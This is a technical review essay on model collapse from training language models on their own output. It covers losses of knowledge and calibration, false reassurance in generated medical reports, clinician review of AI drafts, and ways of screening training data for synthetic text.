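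One question was about what the Spanish wanted in the Americas. In generation 4, the model trained on 25% synthetic text gave the correct answer, "expanding territories under Spanish control", with a probability of 0.945. In generation 6 it answered "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936, and by generation 10 the probability of that wrong answer had reached 0.982. The model trained only on synthetic text was already producing the phrase "a brutal and brutal spectacle" in generation 4, with a probability of 0.078.

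A reader could easily believe that the Spanish were escaping oppression, but nobody would mistake the brutal spectacle for an answer. Moderate contamination may therefore mislead people more than complete replacement, because the model's answers stay plausible for longer.

The prompt format also affected accuracy. In a test on US history with 50% synthetic text, Keisha and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing by about generation 6 when the prompt began with worked examples, and by about generation 8 when it listed the possible answers without letters and asked for a short reply. With lettered options and no examples, the result was in between. Some of the measured loss is therefore a reduced ability to handle the format, and a model that fails on one prompt may still retain the fact.

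### Problems with the knowledge collapse results

Several of the published details are inconsistent. Generation 0 is the unmodified Gemma model, so it should answer identically in every run. But on the question about the Spanish, the table of examples shows it choosing the right answer with a probability of 0.999 in two runs and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.907 in the fully synthetic run. Random sampling is unlikely to explain this, since a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 would choose something else only about once in a thousand tries.

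In a second example, about an alliance in ancient India, the original model gave a wrong answer with a probability of 0.772. The models trained on generated text got it right in generation 1, and the one trained on 25% generated text kept the right answer through generation 6. These results don't match the example's caption, which describes a decline from accurate answers.

The comparison of prompts has a similar problem. The text gives average accuracies of 72%, 58% and 41%, but the axis of the plotted curves ends at about 35%, and an average can't be higher than all the values it was calculated from. The prompts rank in the same order in the text and the plot, so the ranking may be right, but the sizes of the differences are unusable. One passage of the appendix also mistakenly defines the synthetic share as the share of human text. Under that definition, the runs labelled 100% would contain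 no generated text, so the results only make sense with the definition in the main text.

A more basic limitation is that no model was trained only on human passages. Training a chatbot on raw encyclopedia text could damage its ability to answer questions even if people wrote every word. The runs with more generated text did worse, which suggests that this text caused some of the loss, but the results don't establish how much.

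The evidence on confidence is weaker still. Keisha and colleagues measured it mainly with the *greedy rate*, the share of answers in which every token was the model's most likely choice. A one-token answer with a probability of 30% counts as greedy if every alternative is less likely. If each most likely token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 95%, random sampling picks all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The greedy rate can therefore be high when the model is close to guessing, and it can fall because answers got longer. Keisha and colleagues also didn't report the rate separately for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often the model made confident errors.

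The individual examples do include probabilities, but not all of them show confident errors. Another test asked what the *mudras* of Buddhist art are (hand gestures). The original model answered correctly with a probability of 0.960. After general training on half-synthetic text, its wrong answers had probabilities of 0.509, 0.655, 0.741 and 0.176 in different generations. None of these counts as a confident error at a threshold of 90%.

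That test compared training on general Wikipedia passages with training on passages about religion. The reported rates of decline amount to a loss on religion questions, over 15 generations, of about 13 percentage points with the general passages and less than one point with the passages about religion. Generated text about a subject may help a model retain that subject, but the benefit did not carry over to other subjects.

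### A comparison with human training data

*Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared recursive training with repeated training on human answers, a comparison the Gemma experiment lacked. Bhandari and Lingthep used two small Qwen2.5 models and 5,000 questions about biomedical research, each with a passage of source text. In the recursive runs, each model wrote new answers to these questions, and the next model trained on those answers. In the control runs, each new model trained again on the original human answers. In both, training continued from the previous model until generation 3.

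The researchers tested every model on the same 1,000 expert-labelled questions. They scored how well the diseases named in an answer matched those in the reference answer, and what share of the diseases and chemicals it named also appeared in the source text. These are the average changes from generation 0 to generation 3, over two runs:

| Measure | 0.5B, recursive | 0.5B, human data | 3B, recursive | 3B, human data |
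|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with reference diseases (0 to 1) | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Share of named items found in the source | −0.16 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Answer length in words | +6 | +4 | +18 | −5 |

Repeated training alone therefore can't explain the decline. The recursive models also increasingly named diseases and chemicals that the source text didn't mention. This is some of the best evidence that recursive training produces false answers and not only vague ones.

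This evidence is still indirect. The software looked for exact matches, so "heart attack" would count as unsupported if the source said "myocardial infarction". Bhandari and Lingthep say an unmatched term does not prove a hallucination. They also had the models always generate the most likely token, which removes rare content faster than random sampling would.

They did not measure confidence. But the 3B model's answers grew from an average of 42 words to 60, and in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident.

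False answers can also arise when copying is perfect but the world changes. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, models the share of facts a model has right (q) and the share for which it gives an outdated answer (z). If every copy is exact, the next generation has

$$q_{\text{next}} = f + (1-f)(1-u)\,q, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = (1-f)(u\,q + z)$$

where f is the chance that fresh data supplies the current fact and u is the chance that the fact has changed. With f at 30% and u at 5%, the model settles at 90% right and 10% outdated. If u rises to 20%, the figures become 68% and 32%. The model still has an answer to every question, so nothing signals a gap in its knowledge.

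Le trained language models on 2,000 fictional facts that changed at a set rate and found that faster change lowered accuracy and produced more outdated answers. Models that started from their predecessor's weights (its internal numbers) kept more facts when nothing changed, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

### Confidence rises while accuracy stays put

Sumit and colleagues focused their experiment on a model's confidence. In each round, they had Qwen3-1.7B answer the same 3,000 trivia questions, then trained it on its own answers for two passes. They ran the full sequence of five rounds three times. Before the first round and after each one, they tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not in the training pool. They measured its confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, after correcting for its general preference for some letters over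 others.

Accuracy hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. Overall discrimination also changed no more than expected by chance, with AUROC going from 0.711 to 0.704. But the model, which was calibrated at the start, became more confident, and by the end its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. This calibration drift was similar in all three runs.

The model's most confident answers also became less reliable. Accuracy on the 120 answers it was most confident in, a fifth of the test, fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A user who checked only the other 480 answers would have missed 24 errors instead of 16. The model made only about four more errors on the whole test, so most of this increase came from errors moving up the confidence ranking.

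Eight extra errors in 120 answers is small, and the final figure varied by about four errors between runs. Sumit and colleagues also calculated average precision, a measure of ranking that gives most weight to the top. It fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the fall was statistically clear in each run. The loss of reliability at the top is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The researchers set out to test whether calibration deteriorates before accuracy does. One of the three runs supported that hypothesis, and the other two were inconclusive. They drew the distinction between overall confidence and ranking after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment.

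### Why the standard score hides the change

The expected calibration error (ECE) of the unadjusted model rose by only 0.015. It had little room to rise because the starting model was already 96.3% confident on average but got 57.3% of the questions right. Overconfidence accounted for nearly all of the starting model's ECE of 0.391.

These figures also show that the model made many confident errors before it trained on any of its own answers. Its confidence averaged 96.3% over the 600 answers. Even if it was 100% confident in all 344 right answers, its confidence in the 256 wrong ones must have averaged at least 91%.

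Sumit and colleagues first rescaled the starting model's confidence to make further changes visible, using a temperature of 10.5 chosen on half of the test questions. With two possible answers, this drastic correction would turn a confidence of 99.9999% into 79%. They kept the same temperature for the final model and compared its average confidence with its accuracy on the other half of the questions, then swapped the halves.

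The +4.9-point figure therefore applies to a system whose operator corrected its confidence once and never updated the correction. A user of the uncorrected model would notice almost no difference, because its answers sounded nearly certain all along.

### What makes the model more confident

Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more confident. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%. Training on A raises A's score by an amount proportional to 0.3, the probability that A still lacks. Training on B lowers A's score in proportion to 0.7. Since A turns up 70% of the time, the average push is

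$$0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$$

The same cancellation holds for any number of answers. The *gradient*, written ∇, is the direction in which training moves the model's internal numbers, and its average over the model's own samples is

$$E[\nabla \log p(y)] = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\nabla p(y)}{p(y)} = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. This rules out a systematic push but not random changes, so rare answers can still disappear by chance, as in the counting model.

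One way the standard loop breaks the cancellation is by sampling with top-p at 0.95, which sometimes leaves A as the only possible answer. Training then raises A's score every time, because B is never sampled to offset the increase. The effect reinforces itself, and the share of steps with only one possible token grew from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds.

The loop also trains on each answer twice. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 70% on each of ten questions, and happens to write A for seven of them and B for three. If it memorised these answers, it would become certain of A on seven questions and of B on three, though its average probability for A would still be 70%. A second pass through the same answers moves the model in that direction.

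Sumit and colleagues tested both explanations by tracking the entropy of the model's answers. In the standard loop, the model kept 79.5% of its entropy per round, so entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. Turning off top-p raised the share kept per round to 85.6%, and training on each answer only once raised it to 94.4%. A model that made two passes through half of the answers kept only 88.1%, so less total training can't fully explain the benefit of a single pass. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later.

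The flat result comes from a single run. That model also ended up 7.3 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test under the old correction, so steady entropy on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee steady confidence on other questions.

### Why mixing in human answers causes underconfidence

Adding human data is the usual defence against collapse. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with the reference answers supplied with the trivia questions, the model became underconfident by 19 points. Accuracy was 56.9%, about the same as before.

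The two-answer example helps to explain this. Suppose the model gives its top answer 95% confidence, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Training on the correct answers raises the top answer's score a little when it is right and lowers it a lot when it is wrong, so the average push on the score is downward, at 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.95 = −0.35. Reference answers also contain words to which the model had given low probability, and training on them spreads out its probabilities.

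This improved the uncorrected model's calibration, lowering its ECE by 0.072 to about 0.32, though the model was presumably still overconfident. The temperature of 10.5 had been right for the original model, which was much more overconfident, but it now corrected too much. The underconfidence here comes from combining the model with an outdated correction.

An underconfident system makes fewer errors above a fixed threshold, but it also sends more correct answers for checking. The reference answers protected the ranking, with about 14 errors in the most confident fifth instead of 24. An organisation that adds human data to a self-trained model therefore has good reason to continue, provided it refits the temperature afterwards. Sumit and colleagues could refit it nearly as well without labelled answers.

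### A remedy that blames overconfidence

Some researchers regard overconfidence as a cause of collapse as well as a result. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, observed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to text it generated than to text it has not seen. They argue that training a model on its own text strengthens the patterns it already favours and crowds out rarer ones. Their remedy, *truncated cross-entropy*, ignores tokens the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, usually 90%.

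They illustrate the idea with a bell curve. If a model trains only on samples at least a standard deviations from the centre, the variance of those samples is larger than the original by a factor of

$$\eta(a) = 1 + \frac{a\,\phi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it that lies below a. If recursive training shrinks the variance by 10% per round, a value of about 0.13 offsets the loss. That means leaving out the central 10% of samples. Leaving out too many makes the variance grow without limit, which also happened in the researchers' simulation when they set the threshold too low.

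They then trained two language models of about one billion parameters, from the Llama and Gemma families, in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added a new batch of human text. They tested factual knowledge by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to a true continuation of a passage than to a false one. Guessing would score 50%. After the last stage on Wikipedia text, the Llama model scored 71.4% with the remedy and 69.2% without it, and the Gemma model scored 69.7% and 68.1%, respectively.

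The remedy also delayed the fall below a score of 75% on the part of the data that the models rewrote at every stage. This delay is given as a factor of 2.3 in the abstract but 1.7 in the conclusion.

These results suggest that ignoring confident tokens can slow the loss of facts, but they don't establish that overconfidence caused the loss. Ignoring those tokens also changes how much the model learns from rare words, which could help whether or not its answers are overconfident. A high probability for its own text isn't overconfidence in the usual sense, because it may accurately reflect how likely the model is to write such text. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues did not measure calibration.

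Sumit and colleagues did measure it when they tried this remedy and others in their own loop. The table gives the calibration drift after five rounds and the average number of errors among the 120 most confident answers:

| Training method | Calibration drift, in points | AUROC | Errors in top 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.711 | 16 |
| Standard loop | +4.9 | 0.704 | 24 |
| One pass instead of two | −1.7 | 0.727 | 19 |
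| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 20 |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 11 |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 14 |

Truncated cross-entropy kept average confidence close to accuracy but barely improved the ranking. *Focal loss*, which gradually reduces the weight of confident tokens instead of ignoring them, improved the ranking but caused underconfidence. Refitting the temperature removed most of that underconfidence and kept the better ranking.

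Preventing collapse can also conflict with preventing overconfidence. Other researchers have proved, in a simplified setting, that keeping only the answers a model is confident about prevents collapse. When Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of the answers, calibration drift was +4.6 points, compared with −0.3 when they kept a random half. They ran this test only once, but one would expect drift in this direction when a model is trained on its most confident answers.

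### Revising answers and voting on them

A model can become more confident without being retrained. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answer MMLU questions, then criticise and revise their answers over several rounds. Most of this was done by prompting, which gives the model its earlier answer but leaves its weights unchanged. By the fifth round, highly confident answers had become less accurate, and the researchers report that expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise.

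ECE alone can't show that the models became more confident. If confidence stays at 90% while accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, ECE rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The older model, Llama 2, lost accuracy when it revised its answers without writing out its reasoning, so part of its higher ECE probably comes from new mistakes.

The study's one test of retraining used corrected answers from another team's dataset and was not recursive. Retraining improved accuracy and calibration in Llama 2 but worsened both in the other model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Huang and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of the best repair, which is recalibrating after every round according to their abstract but recalibrating once at the end according to their results.

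Some training methods raise confidence by design. A developer can have a model answer a question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the model for giving it. If a wrong answer starts with 60% of the votes and each update doubles its odds, its share rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the probability of the favoured answer approaches 1, even if it is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback and finds that the most common answer is wrong much more often on harder questions.

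Training on wrong majority answers can still improve a model on other questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 training problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority was wrong on all of them and the votes had converged, but the model had improved on two other sets of competition mathematics problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a milder case in which the votes grew steadily more concentrated while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores could miss the errors that training had entrenched.

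### Why the experiments disagree

Keisha and colleagues' Gemma models lost much of their accuracy, while Sumit and colleagues' Qwen model lost almost none. The amount of text per round doesn't explain this difference. The Gemma models trained on about 256,000 tokens per generation (half of 8,000 passages of 64 tokens), and the Qwen model trained on at most 192,000 per round (3,000 answers of up to 32 tokens, twice).

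The kind of text is a more likely reason. The Qwen model generated answers to the same human-written questions in every round, which kept its topics and format fixed, and was then tested on question answering. The Gemma models were trained to continue encyclopedia passages and then tested on a different skill. Their runs were also up to three times as long, but the fully synthetic model was already incoherent on the history question by generation 4.

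Bhandari and Lingthep's models also practised answering questions, and still deteriorated. Their training was heavier, with three passes through 5,000 longer answers per round, and the models always chose the most likely token. Both choices move training further from the balanced case, in which the gradient averages zero. These models therefore probably became more confident as well, but nobody has checked.

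The results may also depend on whether each generation starts from the original model or the previous one. Le repeated the *Nature* experiment with OPT-125m, restarting from the original model each time. After ten generations of purely synthetic training, the data still contained 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% predicted by the counting model. Missing words probably returned because the original model could still produce them. Sumit and colleagues, like Bhandari and Lingthep, continued from the previous model, so damage could build up in the weights as well as in the data.

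The experiments also use different measures of confidence. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that training a model on its own output can make it express less doubt in its written reasoning. Users would then lose a warning even if the model's answer probabilities had not changed. He and colleagues also studied what medical reports assert, and found that false reassurance tripled to 40%.

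### How far the results extend to larger models

The Qwen experiment gives the clearest estimate of a change in confident errors. If "confident" means the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, the joint rate rose from 2.7% to 4.0% of all questions, and the conditional rate rose from 13% to 20% of confident answers. Sumit and colleagues did not report the rate above a fixed confidence such as 90%. That rate would probably also have risen under the old correction, because average confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

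This supports the premise that confidence in false answers persists, at least in a small model, but gives little support to the idea that the model also loses many facts. The experiments with clearer signs of factual loss measured confidence poorly or not at all, so no single study has yet demonstrated both effects with a human-data control.

All of these language models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the results show no consistent trend with size. Bhandari and Lingthep found more damage at 3 billion parameters than at half a billion. Sumit and colleagues repeated part of their work at 8 billion, where ECE was only slightly higher with the outdated temperature (0.086 and 0.088 in two runs) than after refitting on labelled answers (0.084 and 0.070).

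Large developers also combine generated text with new human text, checked answers and preference training. Each of these can change confidence. In the Qwen loop, the reference answers changed it almost four times as much as self-training did, and in the opposite direction. The small experiments are therefore not enough to predict even whether a leading model would become more or less confident.

They are much closer to what a small organisation does when it repeatedly fine-tunes an open model on the model's own answers. Two passes and a top-p of 0.95 are common settings, and an organisation that uses them could let more confident errors through its checks while its accuracy score stays the same.

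## False reassurance in models trained on generated medical records

In a preprint posted in January 2026, He and colleagues tested what would happen if hospitals kept retraining models on generated records that nobody had corrected. It is the fullest test of the safety argument in a field where a missed fact can kill someone. They ran the same training loop on several kinds of medical record:

| Material | Amount | Model |
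|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports, text only | 216,307 | GPT-2 |
| General clinical notes | 790 | GPT-2 |
| Glaucoma notes from a Beijing hospital | 1,000 | Qwen3-8B |
| Discharge instructions, based on a patient's diagnoses and medications | 9,464 | GPT-2 medium |
| Reports written from chest X-ray images | 9,781 | R2GenGPT |
| Chest X-ray images | 5,534 | An image generator |

Generation 0 trained on human-written records. Each later generation, up to generation 4, started from the same base model and trained only on the previous generation's output. Because the later models differ from generation 0 mainly in their training text, generation 0 serves as the human-data control that the Gemma experiment lacked.

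### What the models lost

In the X-ray reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200, and 95% of generation 4's reports followed one narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures appeared in 0% of the sampled reports. (A figure caption places this result in the discharge instructions instead, but these are findings one would expect in X-ray reports.)

On real clinical notes, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 17 at generation 0 to 787 at generation 4. The number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the human notes to 222 in the last generated set. Part of that fall is due to text length, because a shorter text contains fewer terms, and the word counts imply that the human notes ran to about 447,000 words and the first generated set to only 260,000. But the generated sets were all of similar length, and the number of terms still fell from 464 in the first to 222 in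 the last.

The difference in length also explains why the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) rose from 0.042 to 0.070 in the first generated set, which could be mistaken for a more varied vocabulary.

Variety is a more misleading measure of quality in the glaucoma notes. Their vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but terms for classifying the disease became 78.5% rarer and the models left more of the 12 standard sections incomplete. He and colleagues attribute the new words to irrelevant, non-clinical text. Someone who used shrinking vocabulary as the warning sign would have caught the collapse in the X-ray reports but mistaken the change in the glaucoma notes for an improvement.

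It isn't clear why the two cases had opposite results, since the model, the specialty and the amount of data all differed. The Qwen model also generated its notes with a penalty on repeated words, which may have made it more likely to use unusual ones. A similar penalty made the models worse in the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues.

Counting medical terms can mislead too. In the discharge instructions, medical terminology appeared to increase by 240%, but useful advice about medication, follow-up appointments and warning signs fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words. The models had also nearly stopped using the patient information they were given.

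### What the false-reassurance rate measures

The best-known result comes from R2GenGPT, a model that writes reports from X-rays. It connects an image-reading network to Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. He et al. trained each generation of the model on the same real X-rays and changed only the reports. They kept Llama 2 frozen and trained about 5 million parameters on the image side, so the language model can't have lost any medical knowledge. The image side more likely learned to produce the same few reports whatever the X-ray showed.

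He and colleagues define false reassurance as a report that states "no acute findings" when a critical condition is present. The rate rose from 13.3% at generation 0 to 40.3% at generation 4. They don't say which X-rays they tested or what the rate is a percentage of, and there are two possibilities. If N is a report of "no acute findings" and D is the presence of a critical condition, the rate could be

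$$P(N \text{ and } D) \quad \text{or} \quad P(N \mid D)$$

Suppose 450 of 1,000 X-rays show a critical condition. A false reassurance rate of 40.3% means 403 patients were falsely reassured if the rate is a share of all 1,000 reports, but about 181 if it is a share of the 450 reports on patients with a critical condition.

The 40.3% figure fits the other results much better as a share of all reports. By generation 4, 95.2% of reports classified the X-ray as normal, so no more than 4.8% can have flagged a problem. If "normal" and "no acute findings" mean the same thing, then between 40.3% and 45.1% of the X-rays showed a critical condition, and the model missed at least 89% of them. This agrees with a separate measure, the average detection rate for five critical findings, which fell from 80% to 8%. If 40.3% were instead the share of critical X-rays that the model missed, no more than about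 8% of the X-rays could have shown a critical condition, which seems unlikely for images from critical care.

The 40% figure therefore probably understates the risk to a patient who has one of these conditions. For a doctor reading a normal report, the risk of error rises less than the tripled rate suggests, since about a third of normal reports would have been wrong at generation 0 (13.3 out of 40.1) and about 42% at generation 4. If a model calls nearly every X-ray normal, it is wrong about as often as patients are ill, so its reports provide almost no information.

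These calculations are only as reliable as the published figures, some of which conflict. The share of normal reports at generation 0 is 40.1% in the text and 60% in a caption. A composite safety score fell from 0.843 to 0.381, a drop of 55%, but the text gives 70%. The strangest conflict is at generation 4, where 95.2% of reports supposedly detected a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the same percentage described the X-ray as normal.

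A likely explanation is that the software misread statements that a finding was absent. To measure detection, He and colleagues searched for keywords and checked the preceding 30 characters for a negation. In a typical normal report, "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax", the word "No" comes more than 40 characters before "pneumothorax", so the software would count the sentence as a detected pneumothorax. If this happened, the model missed even more collapsed lungs than its 30% detection rate indicates.

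Despite these problems, the experiment supports the premise that lost content produces false answers. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the extra errors were mainly omissions. Omissions make most texts less informative, but a radiology report that omits every abnormality implies that the patient has none.

### Two meanings of confidence

He and colleagues conclude that "false diagnostic confidence" hides the damage, but they use the word confidence for two different things.

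In the text experiments, false reassurance means low perplexity on the model's own output. A GPT-2 model trained for four generations on purely synthetic X-ray reports had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones. A perplexity of 1.08 corresponds to a probability of roughly 93% per token. The model used only 62 different words, so its next word was easy to predict. Its low perplexity therefore doesn't directly show whether it would be certain of a wrong diagnosis.

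In the X-ray experiment, confidence means reassuring wording. A doctor would probably read "No acute findings" as certain, but the phrase sounded just as certain at generation 0, when it was more often correct. The model wrote it more often in later generations, which is different from becoming more confident in it.

Neither of these is a measure of calibration. Measuring it would require the model's estimate of the chance that each X-ray shows a given condition, such as a collapsed lung. R2GenGPT's internal probabilities might have revealed doubt that its wording did not express. The study therefore shows that false answers keep their confident tone, but not that the model's confidence in them rose.

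### What the physicians judged

Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries, covering 25 patients and four generations, until each was fit for clinical use. They did not know which generation had written which summary. In this part of the study, "generation 1" is the model that trained on real summaries:

| Generation | Text changed in editing | Generated text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (real summaries) | 56.8% | 59.1% |
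| 2 | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 87.6% | under 22% |

The physicians' edits confirm that the summaries became nearly useless after two rounds of training on generated text, though the starting model was already poor. The physicians didn't see the X-ray reports or rate anything for false reassurance or confidence.

He and colleagues also argue that their physician evaluation shows human review failing in practice, because hurried readers miss problems in fluent text. I don't think it shows this, because nobody tested hurried readers, and the physicians who took part noticed the bad text and rewrote it.

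Damage this severe would also be hard to miss in a hospital. By generation 4, only 0.9% of the X-ray reports were unique and together they used only 94 different words, so a radiologist would keep seeing the same report for different patients. Milder contamination is more likely to go unnoticed, as the Gemma experiment suggested.

### How well the remedies worked

He and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-2 models that wrote X-ray reports. They mixed real reports into each training set, increased the number of generated reports, or filtered the data. The filter kept the generated reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports, which are more likely to contain rare findings. These are the results at generation 4:

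| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| All generated, 5,000 reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| All generated, rising to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | – |
| 75% real | 6.2 | – |

The original model's perplexity was about 5.4, so making a quarter of the data real prevented nearly all of the damage on this measure, but it had no visible effect on the variety of the output. The filter doubled the vocabulary to 93 words, still far below the thousands that the original model used, and raised the density of medical terms from 49% to 65% of its original level. A developer who checked only perplexity would conclude that 25% real data was almost enough, but He and colleagues recommend at least 50% to 75%.

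Adding more generated reports didn't help, and perplexity was higher than with a fixed number of reports. The models made ten passes through their data regardless of its size, so the larger sets also meant more training on bad text. The size of the difference is uncertain because perplexity varied widely between reports, with a standard deviation of 209 in the fixed-size test.

The image generator gave similar results. When it was trained only on generated images, the share of its output showing men rose from 53% to 70%, and consolidation and pneumonia became much rarer. Using five times as many generated images improved the quality score by only about 10%. Combining filtering with 25% real images improved it by 40%, to nearly the level reached with 50% real images and no filtering.

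He and colleagues report no results for these remedies on R2GenGPT. Real reports would probably have reduced false reassurance too, but the experiment does not show how many a hospital would need.

### How hospitals review AI drafts

The experiment assumes full replacement and no human correction, which, as He and colleagues acknowledge, accelerates what may happen more gradually. At the hospitals that have published data, clinicians read and sign the drafts.

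In two months of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe, software that drafts a note from the recorded conversation with a patient, for 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that, among the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Light editing was often reasonable, since physicians who rated 356 drafts found nothing wrong with 68% of them. But 18% omitted something the physician would have included, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left in. The physicians rated only the drafts, so the ratings don't show how many errors remained in the signed notes.

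*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also reports that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing, most heavily in the assessment and plan section. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits at the University of California, Irvine, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* Clinicians mostly corrected facts. Tests, procedures or orders accounted for 40.0% of edits, and diagnoses for 25.9%. Only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". The sample included only edited notes, so it can't be used to estimate how often clinicians miss an overconfident sentence.

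Reviewers may be worst at catching false reassurance, because it is an error of omission. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the paper warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

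Even imperfect review can change where the loop ends up. Let t be the share of real nodules mentioned in the training reports. Suppose a model trained on them mentions a fraction a of that share, and a radiologist who checks the X-ray restores each missing nodule with probability r. The next training set then has

$$t_{\text{next}} = at + r(1-at), \qquad \text{which settles at} \quad \frac{r}{1-a(1-r)}$$

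In an invented example where a is 70% and nobody reviews the drafts, 24% of nodules remain after four rounds, and eventually none do. If radiologists restore half of the missing nodules each round, the share settles at 77%. If they restore a tenth, it settles at 27%. Review therefore provides a continuing supply of human data, as long as the reviewer looks at the X-ray and not only at the draft.

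### Whether the records become training data

There is much less evidence about whether developers train medical models on generated notes. He and colleagues state that such notes are already entering training sets, but the three works they cite are from 2022 and 2023, too early to show whether developers train on notes from recent AI scribes. The X-ray reports in their own experiment date from 2011 to 2016, so they contain no text from modern chatbots, and researchers can keep using collections like this.

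Hospitals may also be able to separate generated text from human text. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) used more than 97,000 pairs of AI drafts and signed sections from records at Irvine. A hospital that keeps such pairs can leave the drafts out of a training set, or train only on sections that a clinician substantially rewrote. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend permanent labels on AI-generated content.

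Generated notes can cause errors even when no model is retrained on them, because other software reads them. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, took the records of 300 hospital admissions that predated AI notes and inserted a diagnosis that the record didn't support, worded as a possibility. They then had a language model summarise each patient's stay. The diagnosis reappeared in 25% of summaries when it was related to the patient's main illness and in 16% when it was not, and standard quality scores barely changed.

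These errors would cause false alarms rather than false reassurance. They also weren't worded more confidently, since at most 0.6% of the summaries turned the possibility into a confirmed diagnosis. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the insertions judged 14 to be unsupported by the record. Seven of those reached the summary, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

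## Measuring degradation in training data and successive models

Standard quality scores barely changed when a false diagnosis spread through hospital summaries, and the glaucoma notes got worse while their vocabulary grew. A developer with the training data and the model's weights can use more informative measures, some of which work before training begins.

### Screening text before training

A developer with a large corpus of unknown origin rarely knows which documents a model wrote. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, proposed a contamination score that needs no labels and no access to the model that wrote the text. It combines three statistics, calculated for each document:

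- *Lexical diversity* is the type-token ratio, which they expect to be lower in generated text.
- *Tail truncation* measures how steeply frequency falls from the commonest phrases to the rarest. A steeper fall means fewer rare phrases.
- *Disagreement between models* is the variance between three small language models' estimates of how predictable the document is. Models tend to agree more closely about generated text than about human text.

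The developer averages each statistic over a batch of documents, after trimming extreme values, and compares the results with a reference sample of human text from before generative AI was common. The score is the *Mahalanobis distance* between the two:

$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here f holds the batch's three averages, μ holds those of the reference sample, and Σ describes how the statistics vary together in human text. Suppose two of the statistics have a correlation of 0.8. A batch two standard deviations low on both gets a distance of 2.1. A batch two standard deviations low on one and two standard deviations high on the other gets 6.3, because human text rarely has that combination.

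The distance has no direction, so a batch with an unusually rich vocabulary also scores high. The measure could therefore have caught the glaucoma notes, but it can also make unusual human writing look contaminated.

The developer then chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 5%, scores many clean samples of the same size as the batches, and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. These samples have to be separate from the reference sample. When Myakala and colleagues set the threshold using the same 15 documents they used as a reference, the method wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents. With a separate pool of 100 documents, the rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% for all six kinds of text they tried. However, they had produced all of these "human" documents from templates, except the computer code.

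The score was tested on 36 small corpora with known shares of synthetic text. The rank correlation between score and share was 0.930, but lexical diversity alone reached 0.969. The synthetic text consisted of six repetitive templates, which a simple vocabulary count easily detects. On real output from four small language models, AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, with only 12 human and 12 generated documents per model.

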